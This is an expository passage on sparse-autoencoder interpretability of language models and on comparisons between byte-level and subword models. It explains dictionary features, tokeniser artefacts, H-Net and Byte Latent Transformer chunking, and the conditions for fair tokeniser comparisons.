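In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, x is a list of unit activations, b and c are learned offsets, W is a learned matrix, and each feature i has a direction dᵢ:

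f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. The first term of the loss measures how badly the features reconstruct x. The second is an L1 penalty like the one that led Radford and colleagues to the sentiment unit, but it applies to the features' activations instead of a classifier's weights. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty almost to zero by using long directions and tiny activations.

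Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features:

- "the" = (1, 0)
- physics text = (0, 1)
- "the" in physics text = (0.6, 0.8)

Let b be zero, λ be 0.1 and the state be (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly with the first two features at 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. It can also use the third feature alone at 2.0, for a penalty of 0.20. Training therefore favours the third feature, even though the first two would be a perfectly good description. (It would also lower the value from 2.0 to 1.95, accepting a small error to save a little more penalty.)

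A larger λ gives fewer active features and worse reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between the two, with no setting that stands out, and describes this as some evidence that there is no single correct dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 units. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated units and features for interpretability on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for units and 12 for features. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the 512 units provide.

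One of the features responds to Arabic script. It is spread over at least 27 units, and the unit most similar to it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone looking only at individual units would have missed it.

Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models, including an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Bricken and colleagues saw no clear emotion features in their one-layer model, but *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports features in two families of models, including Llama 3, that predict how people rate the emotion of words in several languages. Changing these features also changes the emotion that the models express. The features cover more than the single scale of the 2017 unit, though a model could predict these ratings without representing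 emotion as people do.

### How tokens shape the dictionary

Many features depend on how the tokeniser divides text. The simplest respond to one token wherever it occurs. Bricken and colleagues found such features in their smaller dictionaries, including one for a "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". This seemed odd, since a model can learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without using units to represent it. The puzzle was resolved when the feature split into many in larger dictionaries, each for " P" in a different context.

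Bricken and colleagues found far more features of this second kind, which represent a token in a given context, than they had expected. One dictionary had over a hundred features for "the". A feature for "the" in mathematical text raises the probability of words such as "denominator". A narrower one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for the physics of gravity and fields raises that of "Lagrangian".

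The numerical example shows how the penalty could produce these features even if the model represents "the" and physics separately. Bricken and colleagues accept that possibility but think some of the features are real. If the model kept the two separate, it could only add the words likely after "the" to the words likely in physics. A feature for the combination allows a sharper prediction.

Some features exist only because of the tokeniser. Base64 is a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The main dictionary has one feature for letters in such strings and another for digits, and the digit feature gives much less weight to a digit coming next. This is because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits, so "8" followed by "9" would have been the single token "89", and the character after a lone digit is probably not a digit. A byte-level model lacks this regularity because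 every digit is its own token.

Finer tokens also create artefacts. The tokeniser splits many Arabic letters into two pieces, neither of which is a character. The main Arabic feature typically responds only to the last piece, and a different feature responds to the first. Tamil and Chinese text produce similar pairs of features. A byte-level model would need to process every character in these scripts in pieces, so it would probably have more such features.

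A third kind of feature, like the compound units in the Pythia models, responds to a word or phrase of several tokens. One of Bricken and colleagues' features predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Larger dictionaries also contain chains of features that follow a standard phrase from software licences, which the model appears to have memorised.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that start with a particular letter. The model must have learned something about spelling to group tokens this way.

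### Reading the model or reading its vocabulary

A feature that responds to every occurrence of "nature" is easy to name, but a person learns nothing from the name that they can't already see in the text. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a widely used public set of autoencoders for the small GPT-2 model. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mostly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

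They give two causes. First, a state in this model depends mostly on the last few tokens, and can be approximated well from the last three alone. Second, some short sequences occur over a million times more often than an arbitrary one, so an autoencoder lowers its average error most by memorising them.

Their remedy is a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The autoencoder adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction, and the features only have to supply the rest:

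x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ + table(current token)

In the numerical example, suppose the table supplies (1.2, 0) for "the". The remainder is (0, 1.6), which the physics feature can supply at a penalty of 0.16. This is now lower than the 0.20 penalty for the combined feature, so the autoencoder can describe the context separately from the token.

With the table, autoencoders reconstructed their input equally well using about 25% fewer active features, and at most 5% of their features responded to a single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of several autoencoders, without knowing which autoencoder each came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table raised the average for one type of autoencoder from 1.7 to 3.0, while the public set they had criticised scored 2.5. They consider the samples too small for firm conclusions.

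The table moves token information out of the list of features that people read, so they can concentrate on features whose meaning is not obvious from the text. The model still contains that information.

A control experiment by Bricken and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the vocabulary from what the model has learned. They shuffled the transformer's weights to destroy what it had learned, then trained an autoencoder on the result. The autoencoder still found many single-token features, such as "file" and "span", but they could not interpret the others sensibly. Single-token features are therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood the model. Features for a token in a particular context are better evidence, especially when removing one worsens the predictions its label suggests it should affect, because the autoencoder is not trained on the model's predictions.

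Common ways of naming features add to the problem. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each of 131,072 features in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, with the five tokens on which it was most active. This takes little compute and covers 99% of the features. But a feature for negative opinions that is most active at commas and full stops would be labelled with punctuation marks.

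The strongest activations can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for one unit in a Pythia model, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens were the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* ("beauty"). The unit also responds to "prime factors" and many other sequences.

Even clearly named features may not be the best tool for a task. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) cites a test on 113 classification tasks in which probes on sparse features did not consistently outperform simple baselines. For a known property such as sentiment, a direction fitted directly to it may work as well. Dictionaries are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to look for, such as the third base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues discovered, which responds to strings that encode ordinary text.

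### The missing comparison with byte-level models

Training sparse autoencoders on both subword and byte-level models could show whether subword models are easier to interpret. Researchers have trained such autoencoders on models of board games, as in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), but apparently not on a byte-level or character-level model of natural language.

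It is hard to predict which features an autoencoder would learn from a byte-level model. Such a model has only 256 tokens, so at most 256 features could each correspond to one token. But the autoencoder would still reduce its error by memorising frequent words, so it might end up with a dictionary full of words, much like a subword model's vocabulary. Those features would show which strings the network itself treats as units, rather than repeat a list the tokeniser fixed before training. Labels based on the most active tokens would be useless because they would be single letters, and researchers would have to use longer stretches of text.

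A fair test would also need a common measure of sparsity. If a subword token covers 4.6 bytes, 30 active features per token amount to about 6.5 per byte. An autoencoder with 30 active features per byte would use 138 for the same text, and each would probably be easier to name because it would encode less information.

Wang and colleagues trained matched byte and subword models from scratch for a controlled comparison, and these would be a natural starting point. However, their byte models also receive learned vectors for short byte sequences, which give the network part of a vocabulary in advance. The test would therefore need a version without these vectors.

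## Byte-level transformers and controlled comparisons, 2024–2026

A byte-level transformer processes four to five times as many tokens as a subword model for the same text, and it uses as much computation on the last letters of "unwatchable" as on the first. Since 2024, some researchers have reduced this computation by building networks that group bytes into chunks for most of their layers, while others have kept the plain transformer despite the extra computation. Researchers can use both kinds of model to check whether a network that processes bytes forms word-like units, and to compare it with a subword model.

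### Chunks placed by uncertainty

Pagnoni and colleagues introduced the Byte Latent Transformer in 2024. Its local encoder layers combine bytes into chunks of varying length, its global layers process one vector per chunk, and its local decoder layers turn the results back into bytes. The global layers do most of the computation, so the total amount depends mainly on the number of chunks.

A separate, small byte-level language model decides where the chunks begin. At each position it gives a probability p to each of the 256 possible next bytes, and the entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty in bits:

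H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H of the next-byte prediction is 5 bits if 32 bytes are equally likely, and 0.08 bits if one byte has probability 0.99 and another 0.01. A new chunk begins where the entropy is high. In "The film was unwatchable.", a chunk is likely to begin at the start of "unwatchable" and unlikely to begin after "unwatchab". Predictable stretches therefore form long chunks, and the global layers run more often where the text is hard to predict.

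The large network plays no part in choosing these boundaries, so they show where the small model is uncertain rather than which strings the large network treats as units. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) makes the related objection that training cannot adjust an external boundary model's chunks to suit the rest of the network.

### Chunks learned by the network

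The design that Hwang and colleagues propose instead, the H-Net, learns its boundaries along with everything else:

1. An encoder of four layers computes a vector for each byte. The layers are of a type called Mamba-2, which keeps a running state and is cheap to run on long sequences.
2. A routing module converts the current byte's vector into a vector qₜ and the previous byte's vector into kₜ₋₁, using two learned matrices. It then computes a boundary score, pₜ = ½(1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)).
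3. If pₜ is at least 0.5, byte t starts a new chunk. This happens when the two vectors are at least 90 degrees apart.
4. The vectors at the boundaries go to the main network, an ordinary transformer, and the others skip it.
5. Each output of the main network is copied to every byte up to the next boundary. A four-layer decoder combines these copies with the encoder's vectors and predicts the next byte.

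A yes-or-no decision is hard to train, because a tiny change in the score usually changes nothing. Hwang and colleagues therefore blend each chunk's output ẑ with the blended output z̄ of the chunk before it, in proportion to the boundary score P:

z̄ₜ = Pₜ ẑₜ + (1 − Pₜ) z̄ₜ₋₁

Here t is the chunk index. A chunk with a score of 1 keeps its own output, while a chunk with a score of 0.5 takes half of its output from earlier chunks. This blending makes the predictions change gradually with the score, so training can improve the score.

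A further term in the loss discourages the network from making every byte a chunk, or almost none:

ratio loss = N ÷ (N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

F is the share of bytes that start a chunk, G is the average boundary score, and N is the target chunk length. For a target of 6 bytes, the penalty equals 1 if F and G are both 1/6, and 6 if both are 1. Its weight is only 0.03, so its effect is weak.

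An H-Net with 680 million parameters and a target of 6 bytes per chunk averaged 4.8. If F and G are equal, the ratio loss at that length is 1.0125, which makes the total loss only about 0.0004 higher than at the target length. The network could therefore use shorter chunks than the target wherever they improved its predictions even slightly.

The H-Net's chunks are about as long as GPT-2's subword tokens, which average 4.6 bytes. Cutting English text at spaces and similar characters gives pieces that average 6.0 bytes, so the H-Net makes five chunks for every four such pieces and must split some words. Hwang and colleagues also nested one H-Net inside another. The inner chunks of this version average 7.0 bytes, so some must span more than one word.

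Hwang and colleagues report from visualisations that the chunks are semantically coherent. Scoring the boundaries against reference word and morpheme divisions, as Hahn and Baroni did for the boundary units in their LSTMs, would test this more firmly. The scoring would be easy because each boundary is an explicit yes-or-no value. Each boundary also has a clear role in the computation because it determines which vectors the main network receives.

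A comparison of two H-Net variants shows that the positions of chunk boundaries matter as well as their number. Both variants had 850 million parameters and chunks averaging 6.0 bytes, but one cut the text at spaces and the other after every sixth byte. The variant with fixed-length chunks predicted text much worse. The variant that cut at spaces matched a subword transformer trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, and the H-Net with learned boundaries did better than both.

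### A plain byte transformer with two training aids

Wang and colleagues asked whether a transformer could do without a built-in chunking mechanism. They trained byte and subword models with about 200 million to 3 billion parameters, in which every layer runs on every token. The byte models also received two training aids that the subword models did not:

- During the first 30% of training updates, the model receives the average of four neighbouring bytes' vectors as one input and predicts the next four bytes together. Each step then covers four times as much text, which comes to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as much over the whole training run. This is called token-superposition training.
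- The input vector for each byte is an average of the byte's own vector and four others, which stand for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. At the "m" of "film", for example, one of them stands for "␣film". The four added vectors are called hash embeddings.

The byte models also had a wider convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring positions. It covered 16 bytes, compared with 4 tokens in the subword models.

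To compare the two families, Wang and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses in bits per byte:

L = E + A ÷ M^α + B ÷ V^β

M is the computation per token, V is the number of bytes of training text, and the other letters are fitted constants. For any compute budget, the formula gives the model size with the lowest loss. Byte models had a lower loss than subword models of the same size when each was trained with the compute budget for which that size is best, but subword models had the lower loss when both families had the same budget.

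Wang and colleagues also fitted the formula to models with neither aid and with both. The table shows the losses these fits imply for a 400-million-parameter model trained with its ideal budget, and for the best model that can be trained with 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

| Model | Loss at 400 million parameters | Loss at 10¹⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes, no aids | 1.061 | 1.147 |
| Bytes, both aids | 1.012 | 1.121 |
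| Subwords, no aids | 1.072 | 1.070 |
| Subwords, both aids | 1.052 | 1.056 |

The main comparison in the paper is between a byte model with both aids and a subword model with neither. At 400 million parameters, the byte model leads by 0.060 bits per byte. The lead shrinks to 0.040 if both models have the aids and to 0.011 if neither does. At equal compute, the subword models lead in every pairing. The values come from fitted curves, so the smallest gaps are unreliable.

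In the equal-size comparison, the byte model with both aids uses nearly three times as much text and about eight times as much computation as the subword model without them, according to the same fits. The parameter count also leaves out the input vectors, and the tables for the byte sequences alone hold about 170 million weights in a byte model of this size. The result therefore shows that a byte transformer can use extra text and computation to make better predictions without a larger main network.

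Another experiment also suggests that computation accounts for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues ran text through the same layers of a subword model four times, which quadruples the computation without adding parameters. This closed most of the gap with byte models in bits per byte. The looped models also did better than the standard byte models on 21 question-answering tasks, at every size, whereas subword models without looping had scored slightly lower than the byte models (56.8% against 58.6% at 3 billion parameters).

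### Access to letters

The byte models had a much larger advantage on CUTE, a test of spelling and of inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing letters and words. At 3 billion parameters, the byte model scored 99.93% and the subword model 80.83%. The table shows these two models' results on some of the 19 tasks.

| Task | Subword model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out a word | 81.8% | 100.0% |
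| Insert a letter into a word | 31.5% | 99.8% |
| Insert a letter into a random string | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| Swap two letters in a word | 18.0% | 100.0% |
| Swap two letters in a random string | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Swap two words in a sentence | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The subword model can usually swap letters in a random string such as "bdj", because its tokeniser has to split the string into short pieces that are close to individual letters. The model has therefore learned the operation, but it often cannot apply it to ordinary words, which it receives as only one or two tokens.

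Model size affected the score less than tokenisation did. The smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.19%, while the subword score rose from 69.89% to 80.83% as model size increased from 200 million to 3 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested the models after fine-tuning that included CUTE-style tasks, so the scores measure how well a model can learn letter manipulation from examples. They don't measure what the models could do after pretraining alone, or the quality of the representations for other purposes, where the gaps were much smaller.

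### Local units without built-in chunks

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that their plain byte transformer groups bytes internally. They had the one-billion-parameter model copy a short string of six five-letter English words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". In one version they removed the spaces. For each copied byte, they measured the model's attention to each byte of the original, averaged over ten strings and all attention heads in a layer.

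In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, even without spaces. Several consecutive copied bytes drew on the same position. A state near the end of "birds" therefore seems to supply information for several letters, much as the last token of a split word in a subword model can represent the whole word.

An attention map shows which positions a layer draws on, but not what information it takes from them or whether the prediction depends on it. Averaging over heads can also hide differences between them. Because every word had five letters, the word ends fell at the same places in every string, so the averages cannot show whether attention follows word ends or regular intervals. Strings with words of different lengths would be a better test.

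A second experiment changed the model's computation:

1. A smaller byte model computed the loss at each byte of the prompt. Bytes with a high loss started new spans, which were about four bytes long on average.
2. The main model ran normally up to a chosen layer.
3. For the next few layers, it received one vector per span, the average of the states in that span.
4. The model added the change that these layers made to each span's vector back to the states of individual bytes, and the remaining layers ran normally:

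ĥᵢ = hᵢ + Δⱼ

Here hᵢ is the state of byte i before the averaging, and Δⱼ is the change computed for the last span completed by that point. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model. Its scores stayed close to normal when they used pooled spans for layers 21 to 27 (7 of its 28 layers). Pooling in earlier layers hurt performance more.

Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than the attention maps. It shows that the model can do some of its later processing at a coarser resolution than single bytes. However, each byte's own state hᵢ bypasses the pooled layers, so the result does not show that the averages contain everything the model needs. The link between the two experiments is also indirect, because the spans come from another model's losses, not from the positions where attention gathered. Wang and colleagues do not report a control with randomly placed spans.

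The same intervention damaged the subword model for almost any choice of layers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that tolerance to pooling is a property of the byte model. But they pooled four tokens at a time in both models, which covers four bytes in the byte model and about 18 bytes, or roughly three English words, in the subword model. Pooling about 18 bytes in the byte model would give a fairer comparison.

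The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a byte transformer collects information about a string near the string's end. They did not examine single units or train probes on the internal states, so their results do not show whether a single unit marks these points, as in the LSTMs of 2018 and 2019, or whether the signal is spread over many units.

### Simulating the benefits of subwords

Subword models differ from byte models in several ways. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* tests these differences separately by giving a byte model one subword property at a time. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on educational web pages. In most of the experiments, it received the property only for the first 50,000 training steps.

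| Property given to the byte model | Effect on its loss |
|---|---|
| Four times as much text for the same computation | Large improvement that lasted |
| Marks at the ends of subwords | Large improvement, lost when the marks were removed |
| Marks at the starts of subwords | Smaller improvement that lasted |
| About 70 million extra input parameters for byte sequences | Small improvement |
| Positions counted in subwords instead of bytes | Some improvement, lost afterwards |
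| Loss averaged per subword instead of per byte | Very little change |
| Prediction of whole subwords | Worse |

Marks at the ends of subwords leak information about the next byte. A mark on the "m" of "film" shows that the subword is complete, so the next byte is probably a space or a punctuation mark. The model apparently came to rely on this hint. A mark at the start of a subword reveals nothing about future bytes, and the improvement from start marks remained after the researchers removed the marks. Perhaps the network learned from them to find the boundaries itself, but only a probe of its internal states could confirm this.

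Wang and colleagues' training aids reproduce two of these properties. Token superposition exposes the model to more text, and hash embeddings provide extra input parameters. Their byte models therefore have some of the advantages of subword tokenisation, which is another reason to report results with and without the aids.

The experiments ran for 50,000 steps, which may be too few to reveal some of the properties' effects. The properties may also interact, so their separate effects need not add up to the whole difference between subword and byte models. Their relative importance may depend on model size, since the extra input parameters made a larger difference in a model with 68 million parameters.

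### Writing systems and token length

In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, nearly all English characters take one byte, but a Chinese, Korean, Tamil or Georgian character takes three. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) tested whether this matters by training models of about 120 million parameters on these four languages. The study compared 16 encodings, which used from one to eight tokens per character, and trained each model five times on the same text.

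For Chinese and Korean, shorter encodings generally gave lower losses. Loss correlated with the logarithm of the number of training steps, which rises with the length of the encoded text, at 0.91 for Chinese and 0.69 for Korean. The correlation was not significant for Tamil or Georgian, even though the longest encodings produced about eight times as many tokens as the shortest for Tamil and about seven times as many for Georgian.

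Jang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much one character contains. A Chinese character usually stands for a morpheme and a Korean one for a syllable, so splitting one means the model has to reassemble a meaningful unit. A Tamil or Georgian character stands for a consonant or a vowel and means little by itself.

The best Korean encoding, which splits each syllable into three letters (강, "gang", becomes "g", "a" and "ng"), was an exception to the general pattern. It did better than using one token per syllable, but a version that uses two tokens for syllables without a final consonant did not. Units that carry linguistic information may therefore help only when their length is regular.

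The results show that the effect of finer tokens in one language is a poor guide to their effect in another. They leave open whether Georgian or Tamil models would benefit from subwords, because almost all of these encodings divide text into characters or smaller pieces.

### Read-out gain in Amharic and Hausa

Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, examined a different confound, which affects comparisons between byte-pair encoding and tokenisers that follow a language's morphology. Researchers often credit any improvement to the linguistic units, but the morphological tokeniser usually also cuts words into more pieces, which changes how much the read-out matters.

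Antall and Saha's main test case was Amharic, in which many words combine a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels. The root s-b-r gives *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker"). Amharic characters fuse a consonant with a vowel, so the two words do not share the root as a string of characters, and byte-pair encoding cannot isolate it. They built a tokeniser that gives the root its own token and used it to train small transformers to find names and dates in news text.

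They tested each tokeniser with two read-out rules. One took the state at a word's first token, which is the usual choice for such tasks, and the other took the mean of the states at all its tokens. The read-out gain of a tokeniser X is the difference between the two scores:

Γ(X) = S_mean(X) − S_first(X)

In a comparison of a new tokeniser T with a baseline B, the read-out accounts for Γ(T) − Γ(B) of the difference. The table shows F1 scores for byte-pair encoding and the version of the root tokeniser that uses a morphological analyser.

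| Tokeniser | First token | Mean of all tokens | Read-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 14.7 | 16.7 | 2.0 |
| Root tokeniser | 12.5 | 25.9 | 13.4 |

The choice of read-out accounts for 13.4 − 2.0 = 11.4 points. The root tokeniser looks slightly worse than byte-pair encoding with the first token, but 9.1 points better with the mean. Someone who reported only one read-out could therefore reach either conclusion from the same tokenisers and training text.

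Antall and Saha explain the effect with a simple model in which each token's state equals the ideal representation of the word plus some error. The squared error of the first token's state then exceeds that of the mean by:

(β₁² − β̄²) + σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1) ÷ m

Here m is the number of tokens in the word, β₁ is the systematic error of the first token, and β̄ is the average systematic error of the tokens. The random errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ. With no systematic errors, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0, taking the mean lowers the squared error by 0.5 for two tokens and 0.75 for four. If ρ is instead 0.95, the reduction for four tokens is only about 0.04, because the states' errors are nearly the same.

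This could be why the read-out mattered much less in two large pretrained models, where it changed the score by less than one point. In such models, each token's state already reflects the whole word and its context. The formula also predicts that the gain should grow with the number of tokens. This held in Antall and Saha's first set of experiments but not in a second set, which used new code and a different way of finding roots.

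To separate the effect of the roots from that of shorter tokens, they also trained a control that gave each word a random root token. In the first set of experiments, the random roots were 4.3 points better than byte-pair encoding, and the real roots were another 4.9 points better. In the second set, the random roots were 3.4 points worse than byte-pair encoding. The real roots improved on them by 4.7 points, nearly as much as before, but this left them only 1.3 points ahead of byte-pair encoding, which was not statistically significant.

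The effect of finer tokens alone varied by language. With byte-pair encoding, smaller vocabularies raised the Amharic score by up to 7.7 points but lowered the score for Hausa, which uses the Latin alphabet, by up to 10.7. Antall and Saha's models had one or two million parameters and were trained on 1,750 Amharic and 1,912 Hausa sentences, so larger models may behave differently.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

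Byte and subword models with the same architecture cannot match on training text, parameters and computation all at once. Computation is roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, and a byte model processes many more tokens for the same text. Researchers can match two of the three, and which one varies differs between studies.

| Comparison | Training text | Parameters | Computation |
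|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, models trained for a fixed number of updates | Similar, but more for bytes during superposition | Similar | About four times as much for bytes |
| Hwang and colleagues, plain byte transformer against subwords | Same | 210 million against 760 million | Same |
| Hwang and colleagues, H-Net against subwords | Same | 680 million against 760 million | Same |
| Jang and colleagues, different encodings | Same | Similar | Up to about eight times as much for the longest encoding |

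H-Net comes close to matching on all three because its main network processes chunks instead of bytes. But this changes the architecture, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of tokenisation.

A fair comparison of tokenisers should meet these conditions:

1. The models learn from the same text, and the researchers state whether they matched parameters or computation. Ideally they report both versions, since bytes won one and subwords the other in Wang and colleagues' study. The parameter count should include lookup tables.
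2. Every model gets the same training aids, or the researchers report results for each model with and without them.
3. The test covers all of the text, including words that a word-level model would replace with "unknown". Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by switching to UTF-8 bytes for any character outside the main script, so that no model had unknown characters. If researchers leave out part of the text, they should say how much, as Wang and colleagues did when they excluded 1.5% of it from their statistics on H-Net's losses.
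4. Each tokeniser is tested with the same read-out rules, at least two of them, and the report gives the read-out gain for each.
5. Researchers measure interventions, and the sparsity of any autoencoder, in bytes of text rather than in tokens.
6. There are several training runs for each model, and a check for runs that failed. One of Antall and Saha's runs with a pretrained model scored zero. Including it would have created an apparent read-out effect of 13.5 points.

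Differences in token count can bias comparisons between single units in byte and subword models. For the sentence "The film was unwatchable.", a unit in a byte model takes 25 values, one per byte, while a unit in a subword model takes 7. If a researcher records each unit's highest value, the byte unit has more chances to reach an extreme one. Recording both units at the last token of each word would give them the same number of chances and ensure that both have processed the same text.
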